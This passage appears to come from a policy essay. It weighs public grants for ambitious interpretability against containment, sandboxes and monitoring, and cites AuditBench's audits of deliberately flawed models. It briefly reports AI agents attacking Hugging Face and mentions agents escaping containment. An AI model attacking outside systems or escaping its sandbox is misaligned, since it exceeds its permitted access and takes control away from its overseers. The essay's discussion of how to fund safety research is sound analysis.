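A sceptic could accept the economic case for subsidising safety research but still think the money would be poorly spent on ambitious interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer most of what a model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott considered its returns so far close to nothing, and Google DeepMind's team moved to narrower problems. A grant for reverse-engineering also uses money and researchers that could go to better tests, monitoring or containment.

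Containment is the strongest rival to interpretability because it doesn't depend on knowing a model's goals. A more secure test environment would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, regardless of why they did it. AI Forge also funds containment work, including sandboxes designed for agents that may be untrustworthy. The Federation itself writes that a strong safety strategy must include evaluations and control measures as well as interpretability.

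Supporters can reply that developers already have good reasons to pay for containment, because an escaped agent embarrasses them and may lead to an investigation. Public money for sandboxes might mostly replace money that companies would have spent anyway. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, welcomed the Action Plan's support for interpretability but also wanted the programme to cover problems that industry neglects, such as how multiple AI agents interact. By his standard, grants are best spent on the work least likely to happen without them. This doesn't automatically favour interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind already employ interpretability teams.

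The most ambitious projects may finish too late. In April 2025, Amodei estimated that a working "MRI for AI" was five to ten years away, which means between 2030 and 2035, and choosing grant recipients can take up the first year of a programme. Anyone who expects dangerous systems before then should prefer methods that already work fairly well, such as probes. Someone who expects AI to progress more slowly has more reason to fund a few long projects that would be very valuable if they succeeded.

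Publicly funded flawed models would help settle this dispute, because investigators can try both behavioural and internal methods on them. In *AuditBench*, the three best tools were all black-box. If that result held with stronger investigators and more realistic flaws, the government would have good evidence for moving its money elsewhere.
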